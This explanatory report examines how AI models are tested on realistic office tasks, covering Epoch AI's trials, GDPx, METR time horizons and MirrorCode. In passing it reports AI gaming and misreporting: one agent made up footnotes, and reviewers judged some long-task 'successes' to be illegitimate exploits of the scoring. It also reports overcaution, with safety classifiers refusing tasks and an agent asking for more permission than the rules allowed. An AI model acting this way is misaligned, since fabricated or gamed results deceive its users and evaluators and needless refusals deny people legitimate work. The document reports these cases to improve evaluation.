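# Testing AI on realistic workplace tasks of increasing breadth

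## What workplace-task evaluations measure and why they were built

Workplace-task evaluations give an AI model a piece of real office work, and a grader judges whether the result is good enough. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave AI systems three tasks from his own office: build an interactive web tool for an economic model, write a newsletter article from survey data, and publish a finished article on two websites. He judged each result by whether he would use it in practice, and reported in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that he would use none of them. The tool ran but gave wrong figures, the article had so many small faults that he preferred to start again, and the AI that got furthest with the publishing made up the footnotes.

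### Basic terms

Most tests of AI, unlike Ho's, are *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed method of scoring. Researchers run them on many models to compare the models' performance. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) traces how these tests have changed. Early benchmarks covered single tasks such as classifying images. As models mastered those, researchers moved on to harder questions of knowledge and reasoning, then to tests in which the model has to act, and most recently to tasks from professional work. Benchmarks also influence the direction of the field, because once a capability has a score, AI companies can work on raising it.

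An *agent* is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. The *harness* (many papers call it a scaffold) is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the early set-up of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Agents had one hour in total and little of the relevant software. Some used a Linux desktop, which does not run Photoshop, so they had to use a weaker free program. The developers later extended the time limit considerably and installed more software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after these changes, so the early limits had not been the main obstacle.

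A *deliverable* is the finished product that a task asks for, such as a web page, a report or a published post. Graders often check it against each criterion in a list called a *rubric*. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's work on benchmarks, gave the example of a legal task about a leak of customer data, in which an answer loses a point if it does not state whether the leak violated a particular clause.

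Ho applied an *acceptance standard* rather than a rubric. An output met the standard if the person responsible would use it without redoing it. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the rubric items on a larger set of Epoch's tasks. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those deliverables if an employee had submitted it. They also don't take 65% to mean that AI is about two-thirds of the way to doing the work, because the models may have met the easier items.

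### Why high benchmark scores were not enough

These tests were built because models kept *saturating* benchmarks while the measured economic effects of AI grew more slowly. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which introduces a large benchmark of professional projects, calls the mismatch between benchmark scores and economic effects a "utility problem". Ho's example was *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. When he wrote, GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, but the effects on the economy remained muted.

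Newer models also fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported tests of six models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks.

Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness. The first is that designers often calibrate benchmarks to the performance of earlier AI models rather than that of humans. They look for problems that current models fail, so a later model that solves them has beaten its predecessors but may not match an employee. Some designers also adjust the tasks to make them harder for AI. The designers of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, used language models to do this, and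 Brand and Burnham could not tell how far it had moved the tasks from what people in those jobs do.

Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Researchers want to run them automatically, quickly and often, and Epoch AI's Ho argues that this limits them to clean tasks with a definite end, while much office work is messy and has no single right answer. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and animation partly because it includes only projects whose results a rater could judge by looking or listening. Even when a task is realistic, the grading may test only part of it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) discusses a task in which the model has to calculate a figure from published bulletins and a consumer price index. The grading covers only the final number, so it doesn't show whether the model found the right bulletins or got the monthly totals right.

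The remaining reason is that developers can train a model for a particular test, much as a school drills its pupils for a college entrance exam. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes an extreme form, "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritize high scores even while their models lag in the abilities those scores are meant to measure.

People disagree, even inside Epoch, about how much of this is the fault of benchmarks. In the podcast, Burnham argued that people read too much into them. He said that a model that does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, can answer self-contained questions of that sort, but nobody should have concluded that it could do a scientist's job. He also thought that AI had already had a large impact, judging by the investment it attracts and the revenue it earns. But his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who develops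 benchmarks, said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy than those that followed when models were getting about half of them right. He suspects that something about long, real-world tasks is hard to capture in a benchmark.

Burnham's point is sound as far as it goes, but accepting it means accepting that the benchmark measures less than an employer needs to know. *GDPval* itself opens with the debate over how AI could affect the labour market. Weak tests are only one possible cause of the lag. Firms may also be slow to adopt a model that would do the work well, and only evidence from firms can separate the two explanations.

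### Breadth, length and difficulty

Barres and colleagues argue that benchmark tasks usually lack difficulties that are common in real jobs. In a typical benchmark, the agent has a clear objective, the information it needs or a way to look it up, and the authority to act, and little changes around it except through its own actions. They contrast this with a human resources employee who has to determine service dates for a group of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources may contradict each other or be confidential. They call this "organizational" difficulty, as opposed to the "technical" difficulty of the calculation, and find that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks are claimed to cover any of its six dimensions.

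A related property is *breadth*, the number of different skills, applications, sources of context and judgement calls that one task requires. It is easier to observe when a single agent works alone. Ho picked his three tasks to cover the weaknesses of AI that mattered in his job, such as long-horizon planning, creativity and taste. He did not use the word "breadth", but this report orders his tasks by it so that they can be compared with those of later tests on one scale.

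Breadth is distinct from length. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and the evaluation organisation METR, requires an agent to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it cannot see. AI has rebuilt one program whose original has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls the guess extremely speculative. The task is certainly long, but it is narrow, because it is all programming and the agent can check at any point whether its output matches the original exactly. Ho's publishing task takes him only about two hours and involves nothing he would call hard, but it requires working across Google Docs, the code-hosting site GitHub and the newsletter platform Substack, each with its own quirks. In February 2026, both agents he tried failed at it.

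A task can be hard for people without being broad. Most adults couldn't solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, yet everything the solver needs to know about the problem fits on a page, and it requires only mathematical skill. A Google AI system has earned a gold-level score there, judged the same way as the students. In his own work, Ho found that how hard a task was for him was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Writing an article was much easier for him than building the web tool, but he expected AI to succeed at the tool first.

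The number of skills and applications a task involves is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. Barres and colleagues note that a task with many participants can need little coordination if their activities hardly depend on each other. The same presumably holds for applications, since copying one paragraph into five programs is tedious but not hard. A broad task is difficult when a mistake or a missing piece of context in one place spoils the work in another.

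Some statistical evidence supports treating work as a separate kind of test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts for date and analyzes a set of benchmarks using factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. GDPval ratings were closely related to a factor for agentic, work-like tasks (a loading of 0.84, where 0 would mean no relation) and barely related to one for academic knowledge (0.13). The result separates carrying out a task from answering a question, but it does not isolate breadth. The separation is also a matter of degree, because Epoch AI finds that scores on different benchmarks correlate highly even across unrelated fields.

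### Two families of test

Researchers have tried to get closer to real work in two ways. Some build large benchmarks, such as GDPval, out of what professionals do. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. *Agents' Last Exam* also uses finished projects, contributed by the experts who did them. APEX-Agents instead has 480 tasks of about two hours each, which professionals devised for the benchmark. Collections of this size cover many kinds of work and let researchers compare models on the same tasks.

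These evaluations leave out most of what surrounds a task in an office. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent receives a single fixed prompt and hands in one set of files. It cannot ask the client what he meant or show him a draft. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, it also gets only the material it needs, with no company policy or strategy to keep in mind. APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects to recreate some of the mess, though it is hard to say how closely this resembles a real company's files. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on such benchmarks would mean that workers could delegate far more and would spend more of their time planning and checking, but they would not expect whole jobs to disappear.

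Large benchmarks are also expensive. Ho estimates that the expert hours behind GDPval's human baseline alone cost around $700,000, based on 1,320 tasks at seven hours each and $75 an hour. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) attributes the uncertainty about AI's economic impact to a mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks, and presents cheaper benchmarks that draw on about 4.5 million queries from real users. These cost one five-hundredth as much as GDPval and still predict GDPval scores by occupation. Outsiders also have trouble checking some benchmarks' results. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which presents a fully public benchmark of office work, reports that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam either release only some of their tasks or restrict access to the reference outputs.

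An office can instead test AI on its own tasks, as Ho did. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has since extended his trial to eleven tasks, giving six models one attempt at each, with roughly the context of a new employee and no human help. The strength of such a test is that the judge does the job and would have to put their name to the result, so they know what is acceptable without having to imagine a client. The setting is also real. Ho's publishing task used Epoch's actual website and a newsletter with more than ten thousand subscribers, and he was alarmed when the agent's cursor stopped on the button that would have sent them the garbled version.

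In exchange, Ho gave up some rigour and convenience. He chose three tasks heavily biased towards his own work, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI to do each one, and used different AI products for different tasks. He was the only judge, and he knew the work was done by AI. A test like this cannot rank models, and lawyers and accountants can learn very little from it about their own prospects, so Ho urged people in other fields to repeat the exercise with three tasks they do regularly. It is also slow, because it has to wait until human judges have time, whereas researchers can run a new model through an automated benchmark as soon as it comes out. Burnham considers the delay acceptable, and expects this kind of testing to turn into case studies that researchers repeat every few months.

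## Choosing the tasks, ordering them by breadth and setting the conditions

### Where the tasks come from

Ho took tasks from his own job because he wanted to learn about that job. Researchers who want to know about office work in general, or about the limits of the most capable models, choose their tasks differently, and a score means something different in each case.

A common starting point for choosing tasks is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total earnings among those whose work is mostly digital, as determined from O*NET's task lists. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. A score on such a sample is evidence about an identifiable part of the economy, but it is weak evidence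 about any single occupation because only 30 of the 1,320 tasks come from each.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew a much wider sample of 6,648 O*NET tasks. The researchers had GPT-4 screen the catalogue and kept only tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save at least a tenth of the worker's time. They then collected one or two concrete examples of each task and dropped any that people with experience of the work did not find realistic and representative. The study's success rates therefore apply to work that already looked suitable for a language model.

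Researchers can also use work that somebody has paid for, as the Remote Labor Index did with freelance projects. The payment is evidence that a client wanted the result, and it shows the price of having a person do the work. But clients mostly hire freelancers for work they can explain to a stranger, so a sample of freelance projects probably contains few tasks that depend on knowing a company from the inside.

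A newer benchmark, *GDPx*, does not try to represent the economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, consider it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves, and they argue that anyone tracking those models should test them there. *GDPx* covers eleven domains, including chip design, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

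Fourteen specialised companies supplied the 206 tasks in GDPx, which are very hard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at the launch in early November 2026, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, as of 26 November.

GDPx is a reasonable way to compare the best models, because it is far from saturated. It does not measure how much ordinary office work AI can do, because its designers looked for tasks that current models mostly fail. A score of 19% therefore does not mean that AI can do 19% of any work outside the benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site also lists only one supplier for nine of the eleven domains, so the score in each of those nine depends heavily on one company's idea of the field.

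Some of the low scores are also due to refusals and strict grading. Several models have safety classifiers, filters that sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In law and finance, the default grading gives no credit for partly correct work, and almost every model scored zero at launch. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out those three sensitive domains and gives partial credit. They think either ranking can be justified. Refusals matter to a buyer who needs help with biology, while a researcher studying what a model can do would rather exclude them.

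### Ho's procedure

Almost anyone can repeat the test Ho ran at Epoch AI. He began by picking three tasks that people at Epoch had done, so a finished human version of each kind of work existed and he knew what a good one looked like.

He then gave the AI roughly what he thought it needed. For the web tool, he supplied the academic paper on the economic model, the original web page and its documentation, a description of each graph and the permitted range of each parameter. For the article, he supplied the survey questions, how they had turned out and all the results, plus links to recent newsletters as examples of the style. For the publishing task, he started from a finished draft in Google Docs.

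Ho limited himself to 30 to 60 minutes per task. He wanted the results to reflect how he used AI in practice, with the time he had, so he chose not to do more *elicitation*, which is the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and feedback to get a model's best performance. He acknowledged that heavier users, especially programmers in the San Francisco Bay Area, might have got more out of the same models. His results are best read as what a busy and fairly experienced user could get in February 2026, which is less than the models could do at their best.

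None of the outputs met his acceptance standard. He recorded where each attempt went wrong, then made two forecasts per task: the probability that AI would succeed by the end of 2026, and the date by which it would have a 50% chance of success. For the article, he gave 5% and a date around late 2028 or early 2029. Forecasting makes the exercise more useful to repeat, because a later test can show whether the tester judged the obstacles correctly.

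Ho advises people who repeat the exercise to choose tasks that take up much of their time. He warns against treating the forecasts as predictions of when they will lose their jobs. Once AI can do one task, workers move on to others, and it is hard to know in advance which of these will be difficult for AI.

### A ladder of tasks for a newsletter

Ho did not pass the product of one task on to the next. A *staged evaluation* uses tasks from a single line of work, ordered so that later tasks need more breadth than earlier ones. A newsletter about data is a convenient example because its products feed into each other. An article needs a chart, it may link to an interactive tool, and someone has to publish it. The table below puts Ho's three kinds of task in the middle, with a simpler task before them and the complete cycle after them. Each row lists only what the task adds to those above it.

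| Task | Skills | Applications | Context | Judgement calls | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a chart | Reading and plotting data | Spreadsheet or terminal | The data file and the meaning of its columns | What to plot and on what scale | None |
| Build an interactive tool | Programming a model and an interface, testing | Code editor, browser | The paper behind the model, sensible ranges for its inputs | Which features readers need, whether the outputs are plausible | None while the tool is private |
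| Draft an article | Analysis, argument, writing | Document editor with comments | House style, earlier articles, what readers already know | What the main finding is, which claims the data support | None while it is a draft |
| Publish the article | Formatting, working through web interfaces | GitHub, Substack | The quirks of each platform, the conventions of the site | Whether the preview is good enough | Emailing the subscribers |
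| Run the whole cycle | Choosing a topic, planning, working with colleagues | Email, chat, calendar | The organisation's priorities, recent news | Whether an idea deserves an article, when to stop revising | Contacting outsiders, committing the organisation to a public claim |

The steps broaden the task in different ways. Drafting requires much more judgement but hardly any new software. Publishing adds two more platforms and the first irreversible action, with little extra judgement. A tester should therefore record each column separately rather than combine them into one breadth score. If a model fails at publishing because it can't operate a menu, better software tools would fix that, but they wouldn't help if it also misses the main finding when drafting.

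The order is also partly up to the tester, who could put the article before the tool. A model could well manage a later task after failing an earlier one, which would mean that something other than breadth made the earlier task difficult.

The safest way to test irreversible actions is to use a copy of the website and a newsletter with no subscribers, so that the agent can press every button. If the task requires the real accounts, a person can withhold permission to send and record whether the agent was about to send something it shouldn't have. Either way, the agent should not learn from the prompt that a mistake would be harmless, because the task partly tests whether the agent checks its work before taking an action it can't undo.

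### Starting the later tasks twice

When each task uses the product of an earlier one, a failure on a later, broader task is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent plots the wrong column in a chart and then writes an article about the trend it shows. The article is unusable even if the agent is a capable writer. The tester can separate the two problems by running each later task twice, once with a correct earlier product and once with the agent's own.

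Some simple arithmetic shows what the comparison gives. Let *a* be the probability that the agent's chart is correct, *p* the probability that it writes an acceptable article from a correct chart, and *r* the probability that it does so from a faulty one, for example because it notices the fault. Its success rate when it works from its own charts is then

*s* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

and the loss due to inherited errors is

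*p* − *s* = (1 − *a*) × (*p* − *r*).

If the agent gets the chart right 60% of the time, and then succeeds at the writing with 50% of the correct charts and 10% of the faulty ones, its overall rate is 34%. Perfect charts would raise that rate only to 50%, because the agent would still fail at the writing half the time. A tester who ran only the full sequence would see just the 34% and might mistake the charts for the main obstacle.

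The value of *r* is worth measuring in its own right. People in an office often catch a colleague's mistake before it goes any further, and an agent that checks what it receives will have a higher *r* than one that builds on anything it is given. To measure *r*, the tester has to look separately at the runs that began with a faulty product.

The comparison is only fair if the two starts are otherwise alike. The correct chart should be in the same format as the agent's own, without extra notes that make the next task easier, and the agent should have the same time and tools with either start. Each start also needs more than one run, since a single success and a single failure could easily be luck.

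### A ladder of research tasks

Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, drew a short, graded series of tasks from their own work at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. They tested six AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents operated a browser by looking at screenshots, and had to get data on fibre broadband in Iowa from the website of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. Each agent ran each of four prompts 25 times, except that Claude 3.5, the oldest, missed the last set of runs because Anthropic had retired it the day before.

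The easiest prompt specified which button to click and requested the most recent data. The agents succeeded in 52% of runs on average, although this figure depends heavily on the definition of success. Claude 3.7 scored only 4%, but in the other 96% of runs it downloaded the right file and then downloaded it again, apparently without detecting that the task was complete. Lovin and Wallsten counted these runs as partial successes.

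The next prompt was the same except that it did not mention the button. Success fell slightly, to 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three agents, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, did better with the vaguer instructions.

The third prompt asked for "all the fiber data for Iowa", by which the authors meant every past release. No agent downloaded them all in any run. Most downloaded only the latest release, some of them several times. The authors admit that the prompt could have been clearer, so some of these failures may have happened because the agents interpreted it differently.

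The broadest task was to find how many locations in Iowa had gained fibre in each year between December 2022 and December 2024. The agent had to work out which releases it needed, download them and do a calculation. Again, no agent succeeded. None tried to write a script to process the data, and those that opened any files used a spreadsheet program, opening one very large file at a time. Claude 4.5 had never collected all the releases on the previous task, but on this one it downloaded the data for all three years in every run, probably because the prompt gave the first and last dates. Even in a carefully designed sequence of tasks, a broader task can be easier in some respects.

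The study also lacks the second start described above, in which runs begin with the right files already in place. Some agents failed to get all the files, so their results don't show whether they could have done the calculation. Claude 4.5 had the files and still did not do it, which suggests a separate weakness. The second start would have shown whether each agent could do the calculation, except for Google's agent, which had only browser tools and so could not do it.

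Lovin and Wallsten used a regression to estimate how each feature of a prompt affected the chance of making any progress. Asking for several years of data lowered that chance by 24 percentage points, and asking for analysis lowered it by another 37. But the regression used three yes-or-no features to explain the differences between only four prompts, so its estimates largely reflect how those prompts compared. Other multi-file tasks could give quite different numbers.

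The success rates are also out of date, as the newest agent in the study came out in 2025. In about a year, the rate of complete failure on the easiest prompt had already dropped from 76% with Claude 3.5 to 4% with Claude 4.5. The design is less dated, because keeping the website and subject the same and changing one or two things at a time showed when the agents stopped succeeding and what they did instead.

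### Length as a separate axis

The third task took the authors 55 seconds, but the agents failed at it after about seven minutes. Yet the best-known measure of AI progress, METR's *time horizon*, ranks tasks by how long they take a person. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The agent itself often takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has the agent attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for short tasks towards 0 for long ones. If *T* is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

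P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β log₁₀ *T*)))

where β is negative and sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when the term α + β log₁₀ *T* is zero, so the 50% horizon is 10^(−α/β). For 80%, that term has to equal about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), which gives a shorter horizon. With a β of −2, for instance, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

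The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days on METR's fit as of October 2026.

But the individual values have become very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human times for those are guesses. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's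 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Outside analysts have mostly found the trend in METR's time horizons more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes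 to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

For office work, the larger problem is the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do 8 hours of an experienced professional's work, and compares that horizon to what a new hire or contractor with little context could do. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. When Ho wrote, horizons for tasks that require using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's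 internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were partly extrapolated from another index, so the ratios are rough, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

Across ordinary office tasks, length seems to matter much less. Mertens and colleagues at MIT fitted the same kind of equation to 12,078 examples from their O*NET tasks, with responses from 41 models. Experienced workers rated each response from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, and a 7 or above meant it was usable without edits. The models reached that level 60% of the time and the quality of an average worker 49.7% of the time. The estimated β was −0.27, so if models succeed at a task 60% of the time, they would succeed at one ten times as long about 53% of the time. In about half of the groups of occupations, success did not fall detectably with length.

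In an earlier version, the MIT group re-estimated the curve on METR's data and got a β of −1.08, four times as steep. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference (−0.99). The group suspects the curve is steeper mainly because METR's tasks tend to have one right answer, whereas many of the MIT tasks have a range of acceptable ones.

Breadth may also explain some of the difference. Every task in the MIT survey had to fit into one prompt with all the information the model needed, and no model had to open a file, use a program or talk to anyone. A week-long task in that form may not need many more sources or decisions than an hour-long one. The survey is good evidence that length alone does not make a language model fail when someone has gathered the context for it. It cannot show how models perform when longer tasks also involve more applications and more people.

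A flat curve also makes the time horizon a poor summary. If success barely changes with task length, a small overall improvement greatly changes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The MIT group therefore prefer to report the success rate at a given length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, it rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. For a ladder of office tasks, the simplest solution is to record how long each task takes a person alongside its breadth, and to include a long narrow task and a short broad one where possible.

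### The conditions to fix and report

A model can pass or fail the same task depending on the conditions the tester sets. Comparisons between models or years are only meaningful if those conditions stay the same or the tester reports what changed.

*Context* is the easiest condition to get wrong by accident. A tester who has done a job for years may leave out details that seem obvious, or may put so much into the prompt that it leaves the AI little judgement to exercise. METR gives its human testers and its agents generally the same instructions, so that neither has an advantage. For an office task, the tester can set a standard, such as everything a new employee would have on the first day, and keep a copy of the exact prompt and files.

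The *tools* include the harness, the software installed and the accounts the agent can use. Lovin and Wallsten note that an agent working from the command line could have requested the broadband data directly from the regulator's system, without a browser. They tested agents that click through websites, and the same models might have produced different results with other tools. Changing the set-up does not always matter much, though. When METR (2026) moved to new evaluation software and a larger set of tasks, its new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

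The *number of attempts* affects what a tester can conclude and how useful the result is. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A single failure is compatible with almost any success rate, so it doesn't show whether an agent is inconsistent or always fails. If an agent fails all 25 attempts, as in the harder broadband tasks, its true success rate is unlikely to be above about 11%. Testers should also say whether they report the average attempt or the best one. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, but that only helps a user who can easily recognise the successful attempt.

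*Feedback* can turn a test of the AI into a test of the person and the AI together. Ho gave two rounds of comments on the article, around forty in total, because he normally gets comments from colleagues on his own drafts. He gave no such rounds on the other tasks. Epoch's later test allowed no human help, so a different result there would not by itself mean that the models had changed. Lovin and Wallsten instead replied "Proceed with the next step" if an agent asked whether it should continue, and ended the run if it needed any other help. This fixed rule was easy to apply consistently, but OpenAI's agent failed in 8% of its runs on the second prompt because it asked for more permission than the rule allowed. If a tester does give feedback, the time it takes belongs in the results, because the AI did not save that time.

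The *budget* covers money, computing and time. The broadband agents had to stop after fifty steps. METR limits time and tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and checks afterwards whether the agent had enough. Without that check, an agent that ran out of budget looks the same as one that could not do the task. Cost also matters to anyone who might use the output. SemiAnalysis publishes the average cost per task next to its GDPx scores, and Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

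The last condition is protection against *leaked answers*. If a finished version of the work is online, the agent may find it during the test or have seen it in training. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or answers. For the web tool, Ho relied on Epoch having shared the underlying code with only a handful of people. The article was harder to protect because he had already published his own version, and he just asked the model not to look at newsletters other than the ones he had linked. Workers can avoid the problem by testing AI on a task before they do it themselves, when there is no finished version to find.

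Keeping the answers private does not stop an agent from exploiting the scoring. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent got a high score without properly doing the task. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. A test like Ho's has no scoring program to trick, but a person who only glances at a polished web page or article could also miss that the task wasn't done properly.

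## Building a working tool

### The GATE replica

Ho's first task produced a web page that looked convincing at a glance. He had asked for a copy of the public interface to GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, which Epoch had released about a year earlier. He wanted the copy to be as good as the official page, where visitors can set their own parameters, view graphs of the results and read documentation. The model has more than forty parameters. The software solves it with a variant of gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in many small steps. Some optional extensions make the simulation especially unstable.

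He gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because many people considered it the best tool for coding. The paper was too long for one message, so he sent a link. Claude Code spent a while looking up the equations and then quickly wrote a web page in HTML and JavaScript.

The page worked, and Epoch AI's Ho thought the part users see was not bad. But many of its predictions were far from those of the official model. In the main scenario, gross world product (the world's total economic output) grew much too slowly. The growth rate also followed a strange path, starting at 5–6% with little automation, falling to 3% as automation increased, and returning to 5–6% around full automation. Ho said that most economists, who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, would probably find this more plausible than the official forecast, but that even they would find the dip odd.

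The page also lacked some features, such as a mode for comparing parameter settings, which someone could have added later. The wrong figures were the more serious fault, since people visit the page to find out what the model predicts.

The interface was easier than the simulation, partly because sliders, menus and graphs are much the same on many websites, so a model's training data contains a lot of similar code. Interface mistakes are also easy to notice, because a missing button or misplaced label is visible, but a simulation with a wrong sign in one equation, or a solver that stops too early, can still produce a smooth curve. Papers also tend to leave out some of the numerical choices that make a solver work, such as the starting guess and step size. Ho expected that a person would have to study many graphs and adjust the code repeatedly to get the simulation right. He guessed that the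 whole task would take someone familiar with the paper several days, at a time when the best models had 50% time horizons of around six hours.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

A tester who has the official model can enter the same parameters in both versions and compare the numbers, rather than judge the curves by eye. The default settings are the place to start. In Ho's test, comparing the results at those settings was enough to show that something had gone wrong.

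If the defaults match, the next step is to move one parameter at a time to its lowest and highest permitted values. With forty parameters this takes eighty runs, and it shows which parameters the replica handles incorrectly. Some faults appear only when several parameters change together, however, and forty parameters with just two values each have about a trillion combinations. The tester can only sample them. If a fault affects a share *f* of all settings, the probability that *n* randomly chosen settings all miss it is

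(1 − *f*)^*n*.

To have less than a 5% chance of missing a fault, a tester must try sixty random settings if the fault affects 5% of settings, and about three hundred if it affects 1%.

The tester also has to decide how close is close enough, because two correct solvers rarely agree to the last digit. One reasonable measure is the largest relative gap in any year *t* of the simulation,

*D* = max over *t* of |*y*_replica(*t*) − *y*_official(*t*)| / *y*_official(*t*),

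where *y* is gross world product. The limit for *D* should be larger than the differences that appear when the official model itself runs with slightly different solver settings. It is best to fix it before seeing the replica, when there is no temptation to excuse a near miss.

To find out that the replica lacks a comparison mode, the tester needs a list of everything a visitor can do on the original page and has to try each item on the replica. Comparing numbers does not reveal the missing mode. Ho expected some bugs to appear only after a group of people had tried many different things on the site.

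### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch and METR have automated this kind of comparison in MirrorCode, the benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, from small Unix utilities to programming language interpreters and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. All of them take typed commands and respond with text, so a scoring program can compare two outputs character by character, which would be much harder with graphs on a web page.

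The agent gets the program's documentation, a working copy to run and some example inputs, but no internet access. It can score its code against the visible tests any number of times while it works. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a solution counts only if its output is identical to the original's on every test.

An agent could try to pass by storing a table of the right answers, so Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests. Epoch also scores the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the code cannot call it. As a further check, Epoch told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

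Epoch launched the benchmark in June 2026, as Mantell and Stewart reported. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Epoch estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. When a model failed, its program usually passed at least 90% of the tests.

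The best-known success is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than forty commands. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but under the strict rule they did not solve the task because they failed a test of date annotations in a rarely used command.

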